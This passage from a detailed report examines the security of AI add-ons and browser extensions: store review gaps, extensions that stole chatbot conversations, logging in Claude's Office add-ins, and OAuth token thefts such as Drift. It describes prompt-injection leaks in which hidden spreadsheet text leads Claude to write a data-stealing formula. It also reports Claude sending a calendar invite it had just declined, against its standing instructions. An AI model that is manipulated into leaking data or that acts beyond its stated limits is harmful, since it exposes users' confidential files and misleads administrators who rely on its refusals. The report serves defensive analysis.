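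The reasoning works for a predictable service such as currency conversion, but less well for a language model. Numerous.ai can test GPT-4 before putting it in a spreadsheet, but it cannot inspect the model's training or fix the model's weaknesses. Oddly, the exemption also means that Anthropic may have no duties under the code when another developer builds an app on Claude, though it has duties when it publishes its own app on the same model.

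It is also unclear how far the code applies to add-ons. Its definition of an app store, a digital marketplace for downloading apps, seems broad enough to include the Chrome Web Store. However, the eight principles never mention browser extensions or Office add-ins, and the government lists the code's coverage by type of device, including phones, computers, televisions and wearables.

The best evidence on compliance is a survey of 600 developers that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in late 2023. Only 16% knew of the code, according to DSIT's *App developer survey* (2024). Awareness was 12% among firms with fewer than ten staff, which made up most of the sample, and 33% among those with 50 or more. Yet for each of several principles, over 80% of developers said they already followed it for all their apps. For others, 50% to 60% did.

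Developers may follow much of the code without having read it, because data protection law and the stores' own rules require some of the same things. But the survey relies on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and nobody inspected the apps. It also took place before the implementation period ended in June 2024. Store operators seem to have more influence than the government. 43% of developers had used information from operators in the past year, and 12 respondents said they valued store guidance more because operators decide whether an app gets published. Developers reported that operators rejected an average of 5% of their apps on security or privacy grounds, but a low rate could mean either good apps or weak checks.

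Much less is public about how well the operators perform. The UK government planned to review adherence to the code after June 2024 and advise ministers on next steps. Its *App security and privacy* (2022), a collection of policy papers last updated in December 2024, includes the developer survey but no such review of operators. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on app security and privacy* reported that respondents to a 2022 consultation broadly supported exploring regulation, but its *UK-Australia app cyber security* (2025) still described the code as voluntary. Australia has since adopted its own version, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Voluntary Code of Practice for App Store Operators and App Developers* (2025), which repeats the exemption for API providers almost word for word.

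### An update that copied private conversations

Both the code and Chrome's policies call for stores to check updates, but a harmful update to the Urban VPN Proxy extension still reached users. The extension offers a free virtual private network, which hides a user's location by sending traffic through another server, and it had more than six million users on Chrome alone. On 9 July 2025, its publisher released version 5.5.0, which copied every prompt users sent to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants, and every reply they received.

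Koi, a security firm, discovered the copying and found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher, including an advert blocker and a supposed security tool. The eight listings, four in Google's store and four in Microsoft's store for its Edge browser, together had more than eight million users, and seven carried a "Featured" badge. Browsers installed the update automatically. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension.

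These extensions read conversations that people were having with other companies' assistants. They were not AI add-ons, since they did not pass content to a model for the user's benefit. The makers of those assistants could not have fixed the extensions, but Google and Microsoft, whose Gemini and Copilot were among the targets, could have removed them because they also run the two stores.

The publisher had disclosed some of what it did. Its consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the monitoring as protection. In its privacy policy, which ran to about 6,000 words according to TechSpot, the publisher said it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated company that Koi describes as a data broker. But on the Chrome store page, the publisher declared it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved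 uses. People who had installed the extension before July never saw the updated consent screen.

Google already prohibited transferring or selling user data to data brokers. It also required a link to the privacy policy and warned that it might remove an extension whose store declarations contradicted that policy. A reviewer could therefore have found the contradiction by comparing the declarations with the policy, without opening the code. Koi argues that Google's reviewers either missed the copying or saw it and did not object.

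The badge does not show which of these happened. Google reviews an extension before awarding a badge, but it may have awarded this one before the July update. Google says it runs at least automated checks on every new version, so version 5.5.0 should have passed those. TechSpot reported that Google had not responded to questions about the badges and that Microsoft said it had nothing to share. Koi sells a service that monitors extensions, so it benefits from showing that store reviews fail, but G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) found the same kind of copying in a later version, 5.10.3.

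The rule Google introduced in August 2026 would require such a publisher to tell existing users about the change. The rule is sensible, but the publisher was already breaking an older and stricter one, and Google had no check that caught it. Google is also retiring the "Featured" badge. Bay explains that higher standards across the store have made the badge less informative, and encourages developers to treat user ratings as the strongest signal of quality. Urban VPN Proxy had 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews, so ratings would not have exposed this publisher either.

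### Extensions that kept their interface on a server

The AiFrame extensions were harder to review because much of the product was not in the package. *AiFrame*, Kahllon's report for the browser-security firm LayerX, describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and had more than 260,000 users. Many borrowed the names of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and several had "Featured" badges. The extensions appeared to be separate products but shared the same code and sent data to the same group of servers.

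Each extension covered the current page with a full-screen iframe loaded from the operator's server. The iframe looked to the user like the extension's own interface. When the remote page sent a request, the extension extracted the text of the tab the user was viewing and sent it back. Fifteen of the extensions also had code for Gmail that could read email threads and sometimes drafts. The operator could change the remote page at any time without submitting an update to Google.

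Google exempts iframes on the assumption that the remote code is cut off from the extension's powers, but this extension relayed the remote code's requests and returned page text to it. The code that did this was in the package, so a reviewer could have seen that an outside website would be able to request the contents of any page. Review could not have shown what the website would request a month later or what its operator would do with the data. Kahllon's report does not establish how the operator used the data either, and is stronger evidence of what the operator could collect.

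The operation continued after Google removed one of its extensions, Gemini AI Sidebar, on 6 February 2025. On 20 February, a copy appeared as AI Sidebar, with a new identifier but the same code, permissions and servers. LayerX lists 80,000 installations for the original and 50,000 for the copy.

Google could have caught this copy by comparing new submissions with the code it had just removed. The British code advises checking a developer's other apps, but that would help only if the operator reused the same account. Google's new limit on extensions also applies per account. In June 2026, G DATA reported that an extension with the same design still had a "Featured" badge and more than 70,000 users. Its name had changed from AI Assistant to Chat AI.

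### When the model changes and the package does not

Kahllon recommends treating extensions that hand their main functions to a changeable remote server as potential surveillance tools. But most honest AI add-ons, including Claude for Excel, also fit that description, so a legitimate assistant and an AiFrame extension can look much alike to a reviewer who sees only the package. The reviewer also has to consider who runs the server and what that company has promised to do with the data, which makes Microsoft's checks on identity and contracts more useful than they might seem.

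The usual limits on access are also weaker for these products. A reviewer can easily reject a currency converter's request to read email because the converter has a narrow purpose. A general assistant is supposed to help with whatever is on the screen, so the narrowest permission it needs may cover every website the user visits.

Approval is even weaker evidence of how an add-on will behave later, because a model vendor can replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions without anyone submitting a new package. Anthropic's switch to Claude Opus 4.5 as the default in its Excel add-in helped users. A vendor could also switch to a model that is better at spreadsheets but easier to mislead, and the marketplace listing would not change.

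Stores had trouble with server-side changes before AI add-ons existed. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023) reports that some voice app developers had found ways to avoid recertification. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025), a study of China's campaigns to make apps comply with privacy law, found that stores review a snapshot of each app at submission and lack practical ways to monitor what it loads later. Developers had trouble too, because an app that complied in testing could stop complying after a new module arrived.

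Reviewing each server change could in principle solve the problem for ordinary software, but it would not be enough for a language model. Asking Claude for a chart in a clean workbook does not show how the add-on handles hidden instructions. To test that, a reviewer has to plant some, vary the wording and repeat the test many times. The result is a failure rate, and someone then has to decide what rate is acceptable, which none of the policies in the table does.

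AI agents are also hard to reconcile with Chrome's ban on running remote commands. When an agent works in a browser, the model sends the extension instructions to read a page, click a button or type text. Google forbids extensions from including an interpreter that runs complex commands from a server, even if those commands arrive as data. Yet it lists Claude in Chrome, so it evidently accepts some extensions that act on a remote model's output. A reviewer can read the list of actions such an extension can perform, but cannot know in what order or on which websites the model will call them.

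Review is more reliable for the ordinary code around the model. A reviewer could check whether Claude for Excel displays the full formula before writing it, and whether it blocks formulas that contain an outside address. If fixed code controls both behaviors, the check should give the same result whichever model is running. The developer can still change that code on its server, but the store could periodically repeat the check on the live add-on.

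OpenAI's directory shows that a host can run automated checks on changes made outside the package, at least when it can see them. Even then, a check on a tool cannot cover every document the tool will later return to the model. Microsoft can see less of what changes in an Excel add-in. Unless Anthropic announces a change to its model or standing instructions, Microsoft may find out only when the add-in starts to behave differently.

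## Noticing that an add-on is misbehaving

When an add-on starts sending data to the wrong place, each party sees only part of what happens, and that part can look normal. In a leak like CellShock, Anthropic's servers receive the hidden text and return a formula, Excel fetches a picture, and the customer's network carries one more web request. Someone who saw all of these events together would probably recognise a theft.

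### What each party can see

The host platform handles an add-on's calls to its interfaces, so it can record which messages the add-on opened or which cells it changed, but not what prompted those calls. The host's records also depend on where the work happens. Microsoft's mail server handles every message that Claude for Outlook fetches, but desktop Excel applies edits on the user's own computer, and Microsoft learns of an edit only if Excel reports it.

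Host records are more useful when an assistant has its own account. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, uses separate service accounts, and Anthropic says its actions appear under those accounts in each connected tool's audit log. An add-on that uses the user's account can leave entries that look like the user's own actions. Stolen credentials cause similar confusion because the intruder's requests use access that the customer approved, as in the 2025 thefts of tokens from the chatbot Drift.

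The model vendor sees the user's questions, any document text the add-on attaches and the model's tool calls. Because it serves many customers, it could notice the same hidden text at several companies, which no customer could do alone. But it cannot see what happens after the add-on carries out a tool call. For example, Anthropic might see an unfamiliar web address in a formula without knowing whether it belonged to a thief or to the customer's chart supplier.

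The customer is best placed to find out. Its administrators can look up which add-ons and connectors staff use, its network equipment can log which servers their computers contact, and a manager can ask the analyst what the formula was for. But a list of connected apps shows what each app can access, not what it did.

### What privacy promises rule out

A vendor can check only the data it still has. Because of its 30-day deletion rule for the Office add-ins, Anthropic generally cannot search January's conversations for victims of an attack that researchers first describe in March. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the cloud provider processes the data when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service. The provider or the customer would then have to do any search of old records.

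Some business customers arrange zero data retention, under which the vendor stores no prompts or outputs. The vendor can still screen each request as it arrives, but without an archive it cannot connect harmless-looking requests made over a week. The arrangement also has a security benefit, since a vendor that stored every confidential workbook for a year would itself be an attractive target for attackers.

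Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (23 November 2026) describes a service that detects misuse without Anthropic or a cloud provider retaining the data. Customers keep the logs in their own environment, encrypted with their own keys, and Anthropic operates the detection. The service is for Anthropic's developer platform and targets "sophisticated misuse", which suggests harmful use of the models more than theft from their users. A similar arrangement could still suit AI add-ons, because the customer would keep the evidence and the vendor would supply the expertise to recognise an attack.

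### Pluto Security's test of the Office add-ins

Pluto Security, which sells help with adopting AI tools safely, examined Claude for Word, Excel and PowerPoint after Anthropic made them generally available in May 2026. Its researchers attached ordinary web developer tools to the side panel and read the requests it sent.

In the multiplication test in Word, the researchers spread the five marker phrases across a document of eight sections, with a random string in the last paragraph. All five reached Anthropic even though the question was unrelated to the document, so the add-in could not have been selecting relevant passages.

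The Excel and PowerPoint add-ins at first sent only a description of the file, which for PowerPoint consisted of slide identifiers and layout names. They sent the file's content only when Claude called a tool to read it. The Word add-in worked differently, so a customer could not have learned how it behaved by testing the Excel add-in.

The side panel did not show users that the document was being sent. Pluto points out that companies have spent years teaching staff not to paste secrets into chat windows, but asking Claude any question in Word had the same effect as pasting in the whole file.

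Administrators had little chance of noticing either. The request went straight from the side panel to Anthropic, so Microsoft's audit logs and its compliance suite, Purview, never recorded it. Pluto also quotes an Anthropic help page saying that Claude Enterprise's audit logs did not cover the add-ins, and neither did its Compliance API, which lets a customer's security tools retrieve records of staff activity. Pluto concludes that neither company's logs would show that a document had left.

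The researchers also found that Claude's account of its own abilities was unreliable. In its standing instructions for Excel and PowerPoint, Anthropic told the model it could not send messages or connect to outside services. Yet the same requests listed tools from the user's connectors, such as Slack, Gmail and Google Calendar. In PowerPoint, Claude at first declined to send a calendar invitation, then went ahead after one follow-up question. An administrator who relied on the refusal might have decided that calendar activity did not need monitoring.

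Anthropic replied that the add-ins were working as designed and that the list of limitations was product guidance, not a security control. Pluto does not dispute this. The reply is fair about the document text, since an assistant has to read a document to help with it. But it does not address the logging problem, because a feature can work as designed and still leave a customer unable to tell later which documents it sent.

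Since 2 December 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to keep some documents out of these requests. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes a setting that stops Claude from reading files that have sensitivity labels the customer chooses in Purview. The setting is off by default, and Anthropic calls it a best-effort filter that does not cover every file.

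### What the logs contain now

Pluto's conclusion about logging was already too broad for Enterprise customers when it tested the add-ins. Their administrators could by then have the add-ins send records to their own logging server, according to Anthropic's general-release announcement, *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*. Pluto does not mention this option.

Anthropic's *Work across apps* states that the Compliance API now includes add-in sessions for Enterprise customers who have enabled the API, with no further set-up. The page already said so in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic's documentation seems to have been inconsistent at the time. Enterprise audit logs and data exports still omit add-in activity. Microsoft is one of 28 software companies that support the Compliance API, Cloud Wars reports, and Microsoft's Purview can now take in Claude Enterprise conversations.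 A customer may therefore be able to use a Microsoft tool to inspect traffic that never passed through Microsoft's servers.

The customer's own logging server has the most detail. Each time a user sends a message, the add-in reports the prompt, the document's address and each tool call with its input and result. After a leak like CellShock, an investigator could find the formula and the attacker's address in the tool's input. But the add-in cuts each entry at 4,000 characters by default, so the log of a long edit could omit the attacker's address unless an administrator had raised the limit. The add-in records the input as soon as the tool starts, so the log includes changes the user then rejects.

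An investigator would have to know the log's gaps. According to Anthropic's detailed reference, the standard set-ups leave out Claude's responses, although Anthropic tells administrators in an overview that the log includes them. Every connector tool has the same generic name in the log, so the name alone does not show whether Claude used Slack or Gmail. The approval field shows whether the add-in required permission when a tool started, not whether a dialog appeared. An alert set only for automatically accepted actions would miss every script Claude ran in two of the three permission modes.

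Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, if an administrator enters the server's address without "https://", the add-in may reject it and stop sending these records to anyone, with no message in the side panel. Customers need to check regularly that records are arriving. They also need to secure the server, since it collects confidential prompts and document contents.

Without such a server, an investigator may have to rely on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Data storage* explains that the add-ins keep chat history there, that Anthropic does not back it up, and that users can delete it. After Microsoft 365 updates in September and October 2026, the add-ins could no longer find some users' history, although the files remained on the device. Storing history locally is still an improvement on October 2025, when Anthropic said that Claude for Excel saved no history between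 sessions.

Claude for Excel can also keep a log sheet in the workbook that summarizes each request and what Claude did, if the user turns it on. The log is weak evidence of whether an attack happened because Claude writes the summaries, even when hidden text has manipulated it.

### Two extensions that posed as AI assistants

These records depend on the developer being honest. A dishonest developer has no reason to report its own data collection, so someone else has to notice it.

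In December 2025, the security firm OX Security found two Chrome extensions stealing people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* names them as "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", which had over 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", which had over 300,000 users. Their operators had copied a legitimate sidebar made by the company AITOPIA, so users got the assistant they expected.

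The extensions asked for permission to collect anonymous analytics, then copied whole conversations and the addresses of all open tabs and sent them to the operators' server every 30 minutes. When a user removed one extension, it opened a page offering the other. OpenAI and DeepSeek had little chance of noticing, because the extensions read the conversations from the page in the user's browser, as Urban VPN Proxy had done.

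OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December. The next day, Google said it was reviewing the report, and both extensions were still available. Google had removed them by 27 January 2026, when the law firm Mishcon de Reya published *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900k users*. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* also reported their removal. OX Security does not say when Google first listed them, so the total time they ran is unclear.

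Microsoft later investigated the same extensions and found activity in more than 20,000 organisations. It also found that refusing the analytics request gave little protection, because later updates turned collection back on. Some AI-driven browsers had downloaded the extensions without asking the user, apparently because the names and descriptions were convincing. Since Edge accepts extensions from Google's store, one listing there reached users of both Chrome and Edge.

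Microsoft could see this mainly because it sells Defender, security software that runs on customers' computers, rather than because it owns a browser. Defender can record which extensions a browser loads and which servers the computer contacts. The extensions deleted their local copies after each upload, so a customer without such records would have had little to examine. Microsoft published searches that Defender customers could run for the extensions' identifiers and the operators' servers, and advised customers to keep an inventory of installed extensions. An inventory helps a customer find a bad extension quickly, but only after someone has identified it.

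Watching network traffic can reveal extensions that nobody suspects yet. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* describes research that, by monitoring traffic, found 287 extensions sending out browsing histories or search results. Some of the developers may have had an explanation, but users could at least ask them for it.

### How long bad extensions stay listed

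Bad extensions often stay in a store for more than a year. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) used historical data to study extensions that were malicious, broke Google's rules or had security weaknesses. They found that these extensions stayed in the store for years and affected almost 350 million users. AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates* gives the study's average times in the store as 380 days for malware, 1,248 for vulnerable extensions and 1,152 for harmless ones.

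Malware therefore left the store sooner than harmless extensions, which suggests that Google's checks had some effect. Vulnerable extensions lasted slightly longer than harmless ones. This second finding is more worrying for AI add-ons, because most of them are legitimate products that an outsider may be able to manipulate. Such averages leave out malware that nobody has identified, so they may understate how long malware lasts.

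Google often seems to miss extensions much like ones it has already removed. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) compared the code and behaviour of 366,617 extensions collected over four years. They found 17,021 listed extensions that closely resembled ones Google had taken down, and reported that 86% of infringing extensions were identical or extremely similar to earlier removals. Resemblance does not prove that an extension is harmful, and many of these were spam or simple replacements for the new-tab page. But checking for resemblance would have been an easy way to choose which extensions to inspect, and might have caught the AiFrame copy that appeared two weeks after Google removed the original.

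Ordinary antivirus tools did little to detect malicious extensions. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and its engines had flagged only about 1%.

*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) found 11 malicious extensions in Microsoft's Edge store whose Chrome versions Google had already removed as malware. They had almost 134,000 users and had stayed in the Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google's removal. When the researchers reported seven that were still available and malicious in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. Microsoft could evidently act quickly once told, so most of the delay came from not noticing that the extensions were malicious.

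Better sharing between stores would help, but they publish little. Chaudhry and colleagues found no stated reason for 72% of removals from the Chrome store, a figure that includes extensions their developers may have withdrawn. Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publish no reasons. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (January 2026) described a group that had spread across all three stores, with some extensions active since 2020.

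Platforms do not always remove an add-on quickly after outsiders report it. *FV8* (2024), a study of malware that hides from automated analysis, reports that 41 of 110 extensions were still online two months after the researchers alerted Google. Developers had updated most of those 41 in the meantime, so some may have become safe.

The problem has continued since the 2024 studies. In *Searchjacked*, a report for the security firm Socket, Tuckner (2026) identified 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that captured people's searches and earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. Some posed as AI search tools. According to Europa Press' *Identifican 319 extensiones maliciosas de Chrome que manipulan las búsquedas* (2026), 264 of the extensions were newly discovered, and operators had used the method continuously for a decade. The operators kept the extensions out of the store's search results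 and found users through paid advertising.

The 13.4 million users belong to one scheme, while the 350 million in the 2024 study cover many kinds of extension over several years, so comparing them does not show whether the store has become safer. The search hijackers show that a large operation can survive even when other companies hold useful clues. Yahoo and Microsoft run the programmes that paid for the referrals, and their payment records might have helped identify the operators.

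### The records an investigation would need

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator has to establish which software was running, what the model received, what it asked the add-on to do and where the data went. The table lists a proposed minimum set of records, based on the gaps in the cases above.

| Party | Records to keep | What an investigator could learn |
| - | - | - |
| Host platform | Each listed version of the add-on, with dates and reasons for any removal; the add-on's calls to read or change content; outside servers that host functions contact | Which package was available, what the add-on changed and whether data left through a host function |
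| Model vendor, and the developer if separate | The model, standing instructions and add-on code in use at any time; an identifier and time for each request; the tools the model called; prompts and outputs for as long as the customer's terms allow | What the model received, what it tried to do and whether a recent change made the attack possible |
| Customer | Installed add-ons and connectors, with versions, users and permissions; prompts, tool inputs and results; approval requests and the user's answers; outgoing network connections; a copy of the affected file | Who used the add-on, what they approved, which data left and where it went |

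The host can keep some of its records on the customer's own systems instead of collecting them all centrally. Excel, for example, could keep a local log of the outside addresses it contacts, so Microsoft would not have to gather details of every customer's spreadsheets.

The parties also need a way to match their records. The Claude add-ins label each session in the customer's log but do not send that label to the cloud provider or gateway. An investigator has to match the records by a separate request identifier, which works only if the provider's log contains it. The investigator can find the person involved only if that log also identifies individual users, which it cannot do if the whole company shares one credential.

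Thirty days is too short for most of these records, because malware stays listed for 380 days on average. Versions, permissions, tool names and server addresses reveal less than full documents, so each party could reasonably keep them for at least two years. Prompts and document contents are riskier to store, and the customer is usually the best party to keep them, since it already holds the original files and can set its own deletion date. But Anthropic offers the logging server only to Enterprise customers and those that connect through a cloud provider or gateway. A small firm on a Team plan has to rely on what Anthropic still holds and what remains on its employees' computers.

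## Limiting an add-on's access and cutting it off

By the time someone notices an add-on misbehaving, some data has usually leaked. How much depends on what users and administrators let the add-on access and how soon someone revokes that access.

### How the size of the grant sets the damage

At a hypothetical company, 500 employees connect an AI add-on to their online file storage, and no two of them share a file. If each employee lets the add-on open only 20 chosen files, an intruder who steals all 500 access tokens can read 10,000 files. If each employee instead gives it access to a whole drive of 4,000 files, the same theft exposes 2 million files, 200 times as many.

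Suppose also that the intruder copies 1,000 files a minute and the company cuts the add-on off after an hour. If the add-on has access to the whole drive, the intruder copies 60,000 files. The cut-off saves the other 97% of the company's files, but the loss is still six times what it would be if the add-on had access only to chosen files. With that narrower grant, the intruder would copy all 10,000 available files in ten minutes, so the cut-off would save nothing. A fast cut-off therefore helps most when the grant is too wide, while a narrow grant limits the loss even if nobody is watching.

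Employees still have a good reason to grant broader access, because a general assistant needs it to be useful. The employee who clicks "allow" gets the convenience, but the employer bears most of the risk.

How long a grant lasts matters as well as how much it covers. A developer often receives a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without asking the user again. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that this kind of access survives a password change and that companies rarely check it after the first approval. An employee who tries an add-on for an afternoon may leave it with access to their mail for years.

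### The false Google Docs app and the rules that followed

In May 2017, people received emails inviting them to open a Google document. The link led to a fake app named Google Docs that requested access to their accounts. If they agreed, the app sent the same email to everyone in their contact list. Google (2017) wrote that it stopped the campaign within an hour by removing the fake pages and apps and updating its security systems. It also wrote that the attack affected fewer than 0.1% of users. Gmail had about a billion users, so Threatpost estimated that there were up to 1 million victims. Google found that the app had taken only contact information.

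An hour is fast, and Google could cut the app off that quickly partly because it ran the mail service, the accounts and the consent screen, so no other company had to agree. Even so, the app may have reached a million people before then, and an app built to copy mail could have done far more harm in that hour.

Google's early changes dealt with false identities. On 11 May, Google (2017) announced stricter checks for misleading app names and warned developers that publishing an app might take longer. In July, Google (2017) described a new warning screen for apps it had not verified. Users could click past the screen, which let developers test their apps before verification. But this also left the decision to the person an attacker was trying to fool.

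The next changes dealt with what an honestly named app could do. According to MediaPost's *Google's Demand For Costly Security Assessments Hurting Small Developers*, Google toughened its rules after a Wall Street Journal story alleged that app developers had sifted through hundreds of millions of Gmail messages. Google created a class of "restricted scopes", which, according to The Register (2019), let an app read, write or change messages, or control a mailbox's forwarding and settings.

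Any app that used these scopes had to pass a review of whether it needed them. Under the deadlines in Google's *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*, developers could apply from 15 January 2019. If they had not applied by 15 February, Google would refuse new grants from consumer accounts a week later and revoke existing ones after 31 March. In May 2019, *Update on Project Strobe* (Smith, 2019) announced new policies for Google Drive as well.

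Consumer apps with restricted scopes also needed a yearly security assessment from an outside firm Google had designated. The developer paid between $15,000 and $75,000, or more for a large or complex app, and owed the fee even if the app failed. One developer told The Register that his firm might have to drop support for Gmail and support only services such as Outlook. The fee probably discouraged some careless developers from requesting access to whole mailboxes, but it must also have discouraged some careful developers who had few customers.

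According to Google (2019), from 8 July 2019 new users in an organisation could not install an unverified app that read Gmail data unless an administrator had marked it as trusted. Employees who had already installed such an app kept it unless the administrator separately restricted access. Marking an app as trusted also gave it access to every Google service that the administrator had otherwise restricted.

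An assessment can show that a developer stores tokens carefully at the time, but it does not limit what a thief can do with a token that leaks later.

### A consent screen that gave away an extension

Some permissions are dangerous even though they expose no files. Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that protects companies against data leaks. According to the company, one of its employees received an email in December 2024 that posed as a warning from the Chrome Web Store. The email linked to a real Google consent screen, where the employee gave the attacker's app permission to manage Cyberhaven's store listings.

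The attacker used that permission to publish a malicious version of the extension on 25 December, and Chrome installed it on customers' computers as an ordinary update. Cyberhaven noticed late the same day and removed it within about an hour. Two-step sign-in on the employee's account did not prevent the attack, because the employee was approving an app, not signing in.

This grant covered only one function of one account, but it let the attacker run code in the browsers of Cyberhaven's customers. A reviewer who judged it by the number of files it opened would have rated it harmless. Google's review of the new version did not stop the attack. A host platform could reduce this risk by requiring a second person at the developer to approve each release, so that one mistaken click would not be enough.

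### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Salesloft held tokens that gave access to those records.

An intruder stole and used Drift's tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts without needing to mislead Drift's AI model. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access between March and June 2025 to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, and from there reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported for Google that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy large volumes of data out of the Salesforce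 accounts, then searched the data for passwords and access keys.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), published on 26 August, reported possible access to the data of "a small number of customers". Google was counting possible victims, which may explain part of the gap. But Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, also put the number in the hundreds, so Salesforce's wording seems to understate it.

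Three companies could cut Drift off, and each acted on a different part of the problem. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft announced it had found a security issue, asked Drift administrators to reconnect, and said customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected.

That last assurance was wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace. The tokens had stayed valid for eight days after the first revocation because the companies had treated a theft from Drift's token store as a problem with one host platform.

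The advice to reconnect was also premature. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing misuse, but it had not yet found out how the intruder got in. Customers who reconnected on 20 August gave new tokens to a system that no investigator had cleared. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Salesforce's removal of Drift from the marketplace had not stopped existing customers from approving it again, and Salesforce did not disable the connection itself until 04:09 UTC on 28 August.

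Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but customers had also connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Only the customer could revoke those keys, one service at a time. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

According to the timeline of one customer, Cloudflare, the intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. The revocation came on 20 August, and Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare then disabled the Drift account, removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions, and disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce until it could give each one new credentials.

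None of this could retrieve the stolen text. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious use. Cutting off an add-on may therefore be the smaller part of the work, because the data it exposed can contain credentials for other systems.

Narrower connections limited the damage. Larsen and colleagues explain that the Drift Email tokens gave access only to the email accounts a customer had specifically connected. The software company Elastic, which also used Drift, found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce data.

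Limiting the internet addresses from which a token works might have helped more. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, and that they should treat any other connection as suspect. The intruder connected from other addresses. If Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses, the stolen tokens would have been useless unless the intruder could route requests through Drift's servers. Cloudflare now recommends this restriction. The list existed before the theft, but customers mostly learned how to use it afterwards, when it helped them search their logs.

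### What had changed by the Gainsight case

Three months later, Salesforce was watching those addresses. Gainsight's software for managing customer relationships also connects to Salesforce. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (Krempges, 2025) reports that Salesforce detected calls from addresses outside Gainsight's approved list and notified Gainsight on the afternoon of 19 November. Salesforce had found suspicious activity at three organisations, and the number grew two days later.

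Salesforce revoked the tokens of all Gainsight's apps and removed them from its marketplace. This disconnected five Gainsight products, although only one had shown signs of misuse. Zendesk, HubSpot and Gong.io also cut Gainsight off as a precaution. The hosts had acted on each Drift connection as evidence arrived, but this time they assumed that if one set of a developer's tokens had been compromised, the others might have been too.

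The broader response left Gainsight's products disconnected for weeks. Krempges's later *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (2025) record that Salesforce approved the main product's reconnection on 11 December, after three weeks, and that some other packages had to wait until late December or January. HubSpot, Gong.io and Zendesk wanted to see Mandiant's report before reconnecting Gainsight.

Deleting the tokens also removed the records customers needed to find out which of their users had granted access, according to Brian Soby, technology chief of the security firm AppOmni (Semjonova, 2025, *New Salesforce Data Breach*). A host could keep these records by marking tokens as invalid instead of deleting them.

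When customers reconnect an add-on, they can reconsider how much access it needs. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, advised its members to grant Gainsight only the minimum access when they reinstalled it. Salesforce also tried a time limit, and in January 2026 Gainsight's customers found that their connections ended 30 days after approval, even with daily use. Salesforce dropped the limit after Gainsight showed that its software already replaced its refresh token at each renewal. Replacing the token makes it harder to keep using a stolen copy unnoticed, but a fixed limit would also have ended forgotten connections.

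In June 2026, the response came even sooner after the theft. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) states that an intruder put unauthorised code into Klue's integration service on 11 June and collected customers' tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue replaced the credentials that morning. On 17 June, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disabled Klue's connection too. The suspicious activity came from Klue's own service, so a list of approved addresses alone might not have revealed it.

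### From Context.ai to Vercel

Salesloft's customers had chosen Drift, but in the theft that reached Vercel in 2026, the customer's administrators may not have known that the add-on was there.

In June 2025, the small AI company Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite", in which AI agents made documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other accounts. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings let employees grant those permissions on their own.

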